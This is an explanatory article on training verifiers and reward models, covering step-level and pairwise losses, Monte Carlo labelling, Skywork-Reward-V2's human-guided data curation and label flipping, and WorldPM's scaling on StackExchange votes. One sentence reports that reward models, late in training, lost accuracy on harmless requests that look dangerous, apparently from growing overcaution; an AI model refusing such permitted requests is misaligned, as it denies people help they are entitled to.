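# Does more preference data help verifiers when its quality is mixed? Data curation versus data scale in step-level reward training

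## What is a verifier, and what data is it trained on?

A verifier is a model that scores another model's work. Given a maths problem and a proposed answer, it returns a number that should be high for a good answer and low for a bad one. Verifiers are useful because a language model that attempts the same problem many times will often produce a right answer among many wrong ones, and a verifier can help pick it out. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths exercises, scored them with a trained verifier and kept the highest-scoring one. The gain was about what a thirtyfold increase in model size would have brought.

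A verifier can also guide a search before the work is finished. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, the verifier scores every partial line of reasoning and the search continues only from the best three. A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards outputs with high scores. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the small open model Mistral-7B this way, with a reward after every reasoning step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a system built on a verifier is only as reliable as the verifier.

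Some outputs need no learned verifier because a program can check them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a learned verifier can be gamed and, unlike a programmatic check, needs labelled steps. Data quality is a problem only for learned verifiers.

### One solution, labelled two ways

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer. A process reward model, or PRM, gives a score to each step of the reasoning. Take this problem: Maria buys three boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 6 eggs and shares the rest equally among five neighbours. How many does each neighbour get? The right answer is 6, and a model might write:

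1. Three boxes of 12 make 36 eggs.
2. Taking away the 6 broken eggs leaves 32.
3. Sharing 32 among five gives 6 each with a couple left over, so the answer is 6.

A labeller who looks only at the final number marks this solution correct. But one who checks each step marks step 1 correct and step 2 wrong, because 36 minus 6 is 30, and then stops. Step 3 follows sensibly from a wrong number, so it is hard to say whether it should be marked correct or wrong.

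Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers alone and acknowledged that solutions with flawed reasoning would sometimes be labelled correct. This happens often on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with mathematical training checked model-written solutions line by line. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

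### The two losses

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assigns each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the rest. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the probability becomes

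$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

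$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, it gives the first an 82% chance of being better. The loss is 0.20 if the label also marks the first as better. If the label wrongly marks the second as better, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards the wrong order.

A PRM learns from single steps. For a solution with $K$ labelled steps, let $y_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the PRM's estimate that the step is correct given the problem and everything before it. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over steps:

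$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

If a PRM gives the egg solution 0.9 for step 1 and 0.4 for step 2, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.51.

These losses use different kinds of label. A step label marks a single step as right or wrong, while a preference pair only records which of two answers is better, and both may be bad. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, so the model can't learn from the pair loss what score counts as good enough. The two kinds of label are also vulnerable to different errors. A labeller who is equally lenient towards everything will produce bad step labels, but the leniency cancels when the same labeller compares two answers. A bias towards long answers doesn't cancel, because it favours the longer answer in the pair.

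The relative form also exists for steps, and the absolute form for whole answers:

| | Absolute label | Relative label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Right or wrong (an "outcome" reward model) | Preference pair of answers |
| Single step | Step label for a PRM | Preference pair of candidate next steps |

In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) sampled several possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated how often each led to the right answer. They paired candidates whose estimates differed by a wide enough margin and trained a verifier on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied from the step where the two lines of reasoning diverge. They argue that this makes a verifier less sensitive to label noise, since only the order of the candidates has to be right. In *Process-based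 Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a language model compares the candidates instead, and the best and worst form a pair. *o1-Coder* (2024) describes how to arrange the values from one search tree either as labels for individual steps or as pairs. Many step-level pairs are used to train the solution-writing model directly instead of a verifier, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that do this.

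### Where the labels come from

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, the standard human-labelled set, in 2023. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. The team collected 1,085,590 labels, then removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. In the main phase of the work, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

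PRM800K is already curated in two ways. The team accepted only labellers who matched the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. It also chose which solutions to label, mostly wrong ones that the current PRM rated highly. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct.

Human preference labels can be much cheaper than this. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes that people on the question-and-answer site StackExchange had cast without intending to label data. They collected about 15 million pairs by taking two replies to a post and treating the one with more net votes as better.

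An LLM judge is a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better or to mark each step of a solution. It needs neither annotators nor a known correct answer, but it must be able to spot the mistakes. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times independently and combines the verdicts into one label.

**Monte Carlo labelling.** Here nobody reads the step. A model called the completer starts from the step in question and writes $N$ continuations, each running to a final answer, and a program counts how many of those answers match the known correct one. If the final answers are $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the soft label is the share of successes:

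$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

The hard label asks only for one success:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the example of Maria's eggs, the completer might start from the false statement that 32 eggs are left and write eight continuations, of which six answer 6.4 and two round down to 6. The soft label would then be 0.25 and the hard label 1, even though the step is plainly wrong. Monte Carlo labels often fail in this way. The choice of cut-off also matters. The bug-exposing study labels a first step positive only if at least half of its continuations succeed, so under that rule this step would be labelled negative.

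Wang, Li and colleagues built Math-Shepherd, the best-known Monte Carlo dataset, in the same year as PRM800K. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several small models, removed duplicates and ran eight continuations from every step with a 7-billion-parameter completer. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, with no human annotation. However, labelling a six-step solution takes 48 continuations, and every problem must come with its answer.

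### How researchers score a verifier

The older test is best-of-N. A model writes N answers to each test problem, the verifier picks the one it rates highest, and the score is the share of picks with the correct final answer. If a model writes four answers to each of five problems and the verifier's pick is correct on three of them, the verifier's best-of-4 accuracy is 60%. If one of the problems has no correct answer among its four, no verifier could score above 80%.

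The gap between a trivial method and that ceiling can be narrow. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) drew eight answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter maths model on seven benchmarks. A majority vote among the eight reached 66.2% on average, and a perfect picker would have reached 74.7%, so a verifier could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points.

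This test requires combining a PRM's step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, while Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest. For step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying gives 0.36 and taking the lowest gives 0.5. Lightman and colleagues tried both and found little difference (78.2% for multiplying, 77.6% for taking the lowest), though multiplying slightly penalises long solutions.

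ProcessBench tests the step judgements themselves. It contains 3,400 solutions, and for each one the verifier must name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. A PRM does this by flagging the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Zheng and colleagues then compute accuracy separately on flawed solutions and on correct ones, and combine the two with a harmonic mean, the F1 score:

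$$F_1=\frac{2\,A_{\text{flawed}}\,A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}}+A_{\text{correct}}}.$$

A verifier tested on ten flawed solutions and ten correct ones might find the exact first error in six of the flawed solutions and clear nine of the correct ones. Its accuracies would be 60% and 90%, and its F1 would be 72. A verifier that approves everything gets 0% and 100%, so its overall accuracy is 50% but its F1 is zero. The two tests can rank the same verifiers differently.

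### What "mixed quality" means

Typical training sets for verifiers contain a substantial minority of wrong labels, and nobody knows which ones they are. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard Monte Carlo labels were right 86% of the time. The released dataset is probably less accurate, because the 86% figure comes from the easier of the two problem sets and from a 70-billion-parameter completer, ten times the size of the one that made the dataset's labels. In the bug-exposing study, people corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or 10.2%. They were revising existing labels, which tends to understate disagreement.

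An LLM judge's average agreement with other raters can hide large differences between types of steps. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, reports 84% agreement between human auditors and its judge on 50 solutions. It also compares the judge with a frontier model using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that give an answer, 0.52 on searches and 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds anything useful, and notes that such steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

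Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions because no three of five experts agreed on them. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%.

Some of these mistakes are random and can go either way, such as a tired annotator's slip. Others are systematic and lean in a predictable direction, as when a completer keeps recovering from the same kind of bad step. An error rate of 14% doesn't show how many of the mistakes are of each kind.

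Anyone training a verifier on such data has to divide a fixed budget of money or computing time between labeling more data and checking the labels. A team with a budget of eight million continuations could label a million steps with eight continuations each. Or it could label fewer steps and use the rest of the budget to have an LLM judge check them, discarding or correcting labels where the judge and the continuations disagree. Preference pairs involve the same choice between collecting more comparisons and checking existing ones. Experiments are needed to determine which option yields the better verifier, and the answer may differ between pairs and steps because errors enter the two losses differently.

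## Does adding unchecked preference pairs improve a reward model?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Skywork AI, tests this question most directly for pairs of whole answers. The team collected 40 million public preference pairs (SynPref-40M) and trained reward models on pairs with their original labels and on pairs that had passed a check. Adding millions of unchecked pairs barely raised the score. Adding checked pairs kept raising it, and so did adding pairs that failed the check, once the team had reversed their labels.

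Liu and colleagues downloaded all their preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the answers or both. To test the data as it was, they trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. They averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4, and the model trained on the combination averaged 68.9.

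The combination did no better than the best single dataset, but it still beat 36 of the 39, so pooling everything is a sensible choice for a team that can't tell the good datasets from the bad. Some datasets produced reward models that were worse than guessing. For example, a model trained on one set of harmlessness comparisons matched human votes on chatbot answers only 41.9% of the time.

### How the pipeline sorts the pairs

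The check has two stages, and people take part only in stage 1. It begins with 80,000 pairs from Skywork's earlier work, from which the company had already removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the benchmark RewardBench. The team then builds up a "gold" set with human-verified labels and a "silver" set with labels from LLM judges.

Before anyone labels a pair, a language model writes a short description of the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer would need, and how to judge the pair. Annotators use this description to make the final judgement themselves, but they must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They discard pairs they can't decide. Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

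Stage 1 runs for eight rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs and keeps the version that does best on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, the pipeline computes $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label. It then fetches the $k$ most similar pairs from the unverified pool, comparing prompts and descriptions, with

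$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

3. LLM judges label the fetched pairs. The prompt for each pair includes up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels, as worked examples. Each judge answers several times, and the pipeline merges the answers first within each judge and then across judges. The results join the silver set for the next round.

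The rule for $k$ directs most of the labelling effort to where the model is weakest. A gold pair that the model gets wrong, say with $p=0.3$, leads to eight new pairs. One that it gets right without much confidence, at $p=0.6$, leads to four, and one at $p=0.95$ leads to only one.

Stage 1 produced roughly a million pairs. Liu and colleagues say fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification, but at their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, the number would be nearer 100,000.

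Stage 2 applies what the team learned to tens of millions more pairs, with no people involved. It uses the best reward model from stage 1 and a gold reward model, which is trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair is kept if its original label matches the gold reward model's ranking and either the best stage 1 model or the LLM judges. To save money, the LLM judges don't evaluate pairs whose labels the best stage 1 model already supports with high confidence. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million passed and the other 14 million went into a discard pool.

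### Twelve million pairs for nothing

Liu and colleagues ran their main comparison on an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. They trained on the accumulated data with its original labels, on only the pairs that passed the filter, and on those pairs plus the pairs that failed, with the failed pairs' labels flipped (the chosen and rejected answers swapped). They later added a run in which LLM judges and the best reward model filtered the same data without human examples. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks at several points in stage 1.

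| | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered, rejects flipped | Filtered without human guidance | Same, rejects flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| Round 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With the original labels, eight rounds of extra data raised the score by 2.2 points. Stage 2 then added 12 million more unchecked pairs, and the resulting model did not beat the one trained on the seed data. Read literally, this means the 12 million pairs erased the small gain from stage 1, though elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues more mildly report almost no gain over the seed set. Filtered data raised the score by 8 points in stage 1 with fewer pairs, and the score kept improving in stage 2. The finished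 8-billion-parameter model, trained on all 26 million curated pairs, averages about 86 on the same six benchmarks.

The stage 2 curves appear only in a figure without error bars, and there is no sign of repeated runs. In another experiment in the paper, reward models trained on three comparable subsets of data scored within 0.6 points of one another, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 6.8-point gap between filtered and unfiltered data at round 8 is much too large to be luck. The 2.2-point gain from unchecked data is probably real too, but it came from the first million pairs, and the next 12 million didn't help.

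The unchecked pairs in these runs were also atypical. In stage 1, the pipeline had fetched them because they resembled the model's mistakes, so they were probably harder than average and more often mislabelled. In stage 2, the 12 million pairs that brought no improvement all had machine-made labels, because the team had put every pair with an original human label into the stage 1 pool. This finding is narrower than "more preference data doesn't help", and it is compatible with results such as WorldPM's, where adding raw human votes kept improving performance on objective tests.

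Liu and colleagues also tracked the score during a training run on the curated 16-million-pair mixture. After training on 1.8% of the mixture, about 290,000 pairs, their 8-billion-parameter model had passed INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, until then the best open reward model and almost nine times as large. A team that collected only 290,000 pairs might not reach the same score, because the filter that approved these pairs depended on all the human work in stage 1. Liu and colleagues also didn't report a run on 290,000 unchecked pairs from the same mixture, so the result doesn't show how much of the score is due to curation and how much to a good starting model. The filtered seed data alone had already brought the score to 71.0, against roughly 73.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

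### What people added

The full pipeline took months to run, so Liu and colleagues tested its parts over a single round, starting from the reward model that scored 71.0. Using only LLM judges to check the data added 0.1 points, which may be noise. Adding human curation brought the gain to 2.3 points. Putting retrieved human-labelled examples in the judges' prompts added another 0.9 points compared with judges that worked without them.

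A separate experiment varied how annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points with the machine-written descriptions and to 3.2 points with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models as assistants.

The 2.3-point and 3.2-point figures are both for careful human curation, but they come from different set-ups. The 2.3-point version had no retrieved examples in the judges' prompts, while the protocol experiment kept the rest of the final pipeline, including retrieval. The two experiments also used different subsets of the data. Adding the 0.9 points for retrieval to 2.3 gives 3.2, so the results appear to agree, although Liu and colleagues don't make this connection.

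Most of the benefit from human curation came when annotators could check facts and run code, which is a more specific finding than the paper's conclusion that human curation is crucial. Unaided annotators produced a gain of 0.4 points, smaller than the 0.6-point spread between comparable subsets, so it isn't clear that having people simply read two answers and pick one improved anything.

A test of label agreement points the same way. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold set by several methods and counted how often each matched the existing human labels:

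| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These results are measured against the team's own protocol. A judge that learns from gold-set examples picks up the protocol's conventions along with anything it learns about quality, and the two are hard to tell apart on subjective pairs. The 93% on objective pairs is more convincing because a search or a program can confirm the answer for many of them.

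By round 8, the run without human guidance had reached 74.2, which is 2 points better than the original labels and almost 5 points worse than filtering with human guidance. Automatic filtering therefore helps somewhat, and the 0.1 points from the one-round test may understate its effect. But this run also relied partly on human input, since it filtered the same pairs that the main pipeline had fetched by comparing the model with human labels.

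It is unclear how far these results apply to newer judges. Early in the project, the judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models, and Liu and colleagues say cost kept them from scaling automatic curation with the strongest reasoning models of the time. They later pooled all the judges from the project. The group averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 85.8 of the reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs, so judges that good might need much less human help.

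Liu and colleagues give an example for a team with a fixed budget, assuming prices of $0.50 for a human-verified pair, $0.05 for a label from a human-guided judge and $0.01 for a pair that goes through stage 2. Buying 50,000 human-verified pairs and 500,000 guided labels uses up the example's $50,000 budget, so it can't cover the several million stage 2 pairs that are also in the plan. Their advice to buy a modest number of careful labels first and use them to sort the cheap data still makes sense in outline.

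### Flipping the rejected labels

A preference pair has only two possible orders, so a bad label can probably be corrected by flipping it. In the table of rounds, flipping the rejected pairs raised the score by 2 points for the filtered seed data and by 4 points by round 8. Liu and colleagues then trained an experimental version of their largest model on the 26 million kept pairs plus the 14 million rejected pairs with their labels flipped. Its average on the seven benchmarks was 88.6, up from 85.8. Part of this gain could come from having more pairs rather than from the corrections, because no run added an equal number of approved pairs for comparison.

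The idea is older than Skywork's study. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, giving each model the same data in a different order. For about a quarter of the pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on those labels. This can happen because a model learns the pattern that most labels share without memorising every exception.

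To check whether those labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average difference, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths each did worse than random guessing, but flipping the labels in those tenths made them useful training data.

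Models trained on the next two tenths of the pairs did about as well as chance, because the answers in these pairs hardly differed in quality. In one example, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user has in mind, and the other asks what kind of programme. Flipping the label on such a pair doesn't help, since neither ranking is right.

Other researchers have flipped labels in the preference pairs used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answering model without a separate reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model rejected, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a summarisation dataset. On both datasets, training with the flipped labels improved the answering model more than training with the original ones.

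A broader comparison is much less favourable to flipping suspect pairs. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets and scored the resulting DPO-trained models with an independent reward model. Five of their methods for spotting bad pairs came in two versions, one that removed the pairs and one that flipped them. Removal gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons between the two versions. Removal beat leaving the data alone in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three. On HH-RLHF, they retested the approach of Wang, Zheng and colleagues with eight reward models. Flipping lowered the average score from 6.00 to 5.25, while removal raised it to 6.33.

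The apparent contradiction between these results comes from how often the filter is right when it rejects a label. If a rejected label is wrong with probability $q$, the flipped label is right with probability $q$. At $q=0.92$, only 8% of flipped labels are wrong, so flipping produces very good pairs. At $q=0.6$, 40% are wrong, and discarding the rejected pairs may well be better.

Liu and colleagues measured $q$ by showing people a random sample of pairs from both sides of the filter:

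| Reward model used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best stage 1 model and gold reward model | 86% | 92% |

The older models were among the strongest open reward models before this study, yet flipping labels based on their predictions is little better than chance. Yeh and Li's voting methods relied on public reward models of that generation, which could explain much of the damage they saw. The Skywork run without human guidance is consistent with this, since flipping worsened the score at seven of nine checkpoints. So flipping works as a form of curation when the filter is built on good human labels, but with an ordinary filter it is safer to discard the flagged pairs.

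The same table allows a rough estimate of label accuracy in the original pool. If the sample reflects all 40 million pairs, 86% of the 26 million kept labels were correct as they stood, but only 8% of the other 14 million were. Overall, about 59% were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. About one pair in seven in the curated set would still be mislabelled. These figures are only a guide, because they depend on an unstated sample size and on the checkers' judgement. They do make it easier to understand why adding 12 million pairs did not improve the model, especially if many of the errors leaned in the same direction and could not average out.

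### Could the filter be confirming its own biases?

Keeping only the pairs on which a reward model and the label agree can reinforce the model's biases. Suppose the reward model scores long answers too highly. The filter will keep pairs in which the labeller wrongly chose the longer answer, and it may reject pairs in which the labeller rightly chose the shorter one. Flipping the labels of those rejected pairs would make correct labels wrong. Training on the resulting data would strengthen the bias towards length and make the next filter worse.

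The gold reward model is meant to break this loop, since it is trained only on labels that people have verified. It seems to account for most of the agreement, because it reaches 84% and 88% on its own and adding the best stage 1 model improves this by only a few points. However, it can't remove a bias that the annotators share, and a check by people who follow the same protocol wouldn't reveal that bias.

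The benchmark RM-Bench provides better evidence on style, because its hard section pairs correct answers with wrong ones that are more attractively presented. The previous Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3 on that section. The new model of the same size, built on the same Llama family, scored 86.5, and the version with flipped pairs scored 93.5. If the filter had trained the model to prefer polished answers, these scores should have gone down. Smaller models gained much less from the same data, and the one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 54.8, so clean pairs don't prevent style from influencing every model's judgments.

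A bias towards the benchmarks is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a later, stricter search found no further contamination. But their annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and dropped those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark pairs also tend to have a clear winner. Curation may therefore have raised the scores partly by making the training data more like the tests, which would not necessarily make a reward model better at the subtle choices that the annotators set aside.

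Training another model with the reward model tests it outside that loop. Liu and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned on example answers, which averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the older 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered this average to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9, just above the 40.2 of Meta's official chat version. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.9 after training with the older reward model and 52.3 with the new one. The new reward model also agreed with people on 81.2% of a private set of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

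These gains show that the improvement extends beyond reward-model benchmarks. They don't show how much of it came from checking the labels, because the old and new reward models differ in both the amount and quality of their training data. Finding that out would require training a reward model on all 40 million unchecked pairs and using it in the same reinforcement learning setup, and Liu and colleagues don't report such a run.

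## When does raw preference data keep paying off?

Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data and saw no improvement. But in *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained on about 15 million pairs that nobody had relabelled, and their largest model kept getting better at spotting wrong answers. The improvement did not extend to matters of taste, and on the harder tests only the model with 72 billion parameters improved.

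### From votes to pairs

StackExchange hosts more than 170 question-and-answer boards, the largest on programming and mathematics. Readers vote replies up or down, and the asker can accept one reply. Wang and colleagues counted acceptance as an extra upvote, and in each preference pair the chosen answer is the reply with more net votes. Most posts have only one reply and many replies have no votes, so much of the forum yields no pairs.

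A label made this way can rest on a small difference in votes. In one training example, a user asks where a beginner in web development can find freelance work. The chosen reply has 11 upvotes and the rejected one has 8, and both give sensible advice. The team kept such pairs because the size of the vote gap made little difference to the results.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They used each pair only once per model, so no model could lower its training loss by memorising repeated examples.

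### What improved with more votes

Wang and colleagues measured the pair loss on twelve sets of comparisons from outside StackExchange as training went on:

| Kind of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed answers (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Questions with a right answer (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Falls weakly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
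| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | No fall | No fall | No fall |

The flawed answers contain an inserted factual error, or they are well written but off-topic or incomplete. On these, the loss fell as a power law,

$$L(M)\approx a\,M^{-b},$$

where $M$ is the number of training pairs and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Under such a law every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage. If $b$ were 0.1, each doubling would cut it by about 7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may fall for polished but wrong answers partly because they have seen too little data.

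The questions with a right answer cover coding, mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions. Training the 7B model on more votes made its predictions worse, raising its loss, on a set of coding problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The subjective labels came from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots), trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss on these labels levelled off quickly or rose. Late in training, loss also rose on harmless requests that look dangerous, apparently because the models had become more cautious.

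Near the end of the 72B run, at about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly after a slow decline. The gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, spiked at the same time and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. Their explanation is conjecture, since they show the drop in only one run and a change in the incoming data might look much the same. When they later fine-tuned checkpoints from this run, substantial gains had already appeared at 5 million pairs, so much of the benefit came before the drop.

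### Unlearning a preference for long answers

StackExchange voters somewhat favour longer replies, and the models learned this pattern first. Wang and colleagues split their held-out pairs by whether the chosen reply was longer or shorter than the other. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs with a longer chosen reply and 57% of the rest. A model that looked only at length would have scored 100% and 0%. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so most of the training went into learning when voters prefer the shorter reply.

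Here raw data reduced the models' length bias without anyone checking labels. This worked because the models relied on length more than the voters did, and the votes contained enough counterexamples to correct them. More votes of the same kind wouldn't remove a preference for length that the voters share.

This unlearning may also explain part of the stall on subjective tests. If a judge likes long answers and the reward model no longer does, the reward model's score suffers. To check, the team fitted a combined score to each test set,

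$$R=\alpha D+\beta\cdot Z,$$

where $D$ is the reward model's score difference between the two answers, $Z$ holds their differences in length and formatting, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted weights. The second term absorbs the judge's taste in style. It changed little for the trained annotators but a lot for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the effect grew with training. With style accounted for, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three sets.

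But the loss still didn't fall as the data grew, so style explains why the larger model had looked no better, but not why more votes didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that votes and judges also disagree about other qualities, though they didn't test this.

How long more data keeps helping depends on the judge. The team used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers and LLM judges to grade the picks. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions call for concise answers, results improved up to 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge chooses the best output "from a human perspective", the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million.

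### Choosing a source is curation too

Before the main run, Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained a 7B model on each set. They also tried a filter that dropped every pair in which an existing 72B reward model preferred the rejected reply. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column is the unweighted average of the five benchmarks.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Questions with a right answer | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
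|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| StackExchange, maths board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 72.2 |

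All three forums supply human votes on users' replies, but StackExchange leads the others by about nine points. Wang and colleagues credit its strict moderation, which is plausible but untested. Its broad range of topics doesn't explain the lead, since the maths board alone did just as well. The 15 million pairs were raw only in the sense that nobody had checked them one by one, because the team had already tested and rejected two sources.

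Filtering raised the Quora average by 9.4 points and the StackExchange average by only 0.8, nearly closing the gap between the two sources. Checking individual pairs can thus help much more on a poor source than on a good one.

Some of the Quora gain may come from the filter passing on the larger model's judgement. Wang and colleagues investigated this by training models only on pairs the filter had discarded. These models ranked answers almost exactly backwards, and the one trained on the most strongly rejected pairs scored 15.8% on RewardBench. The team concludes that filtering replaces the voters' preferences with the filter's own, and left the main dataset unfiltered. But every discarded pair contradicts the filter by construction, so a model trained on such pairs would learn the reverse of the filter's ranking whether the filter or the voters were right.

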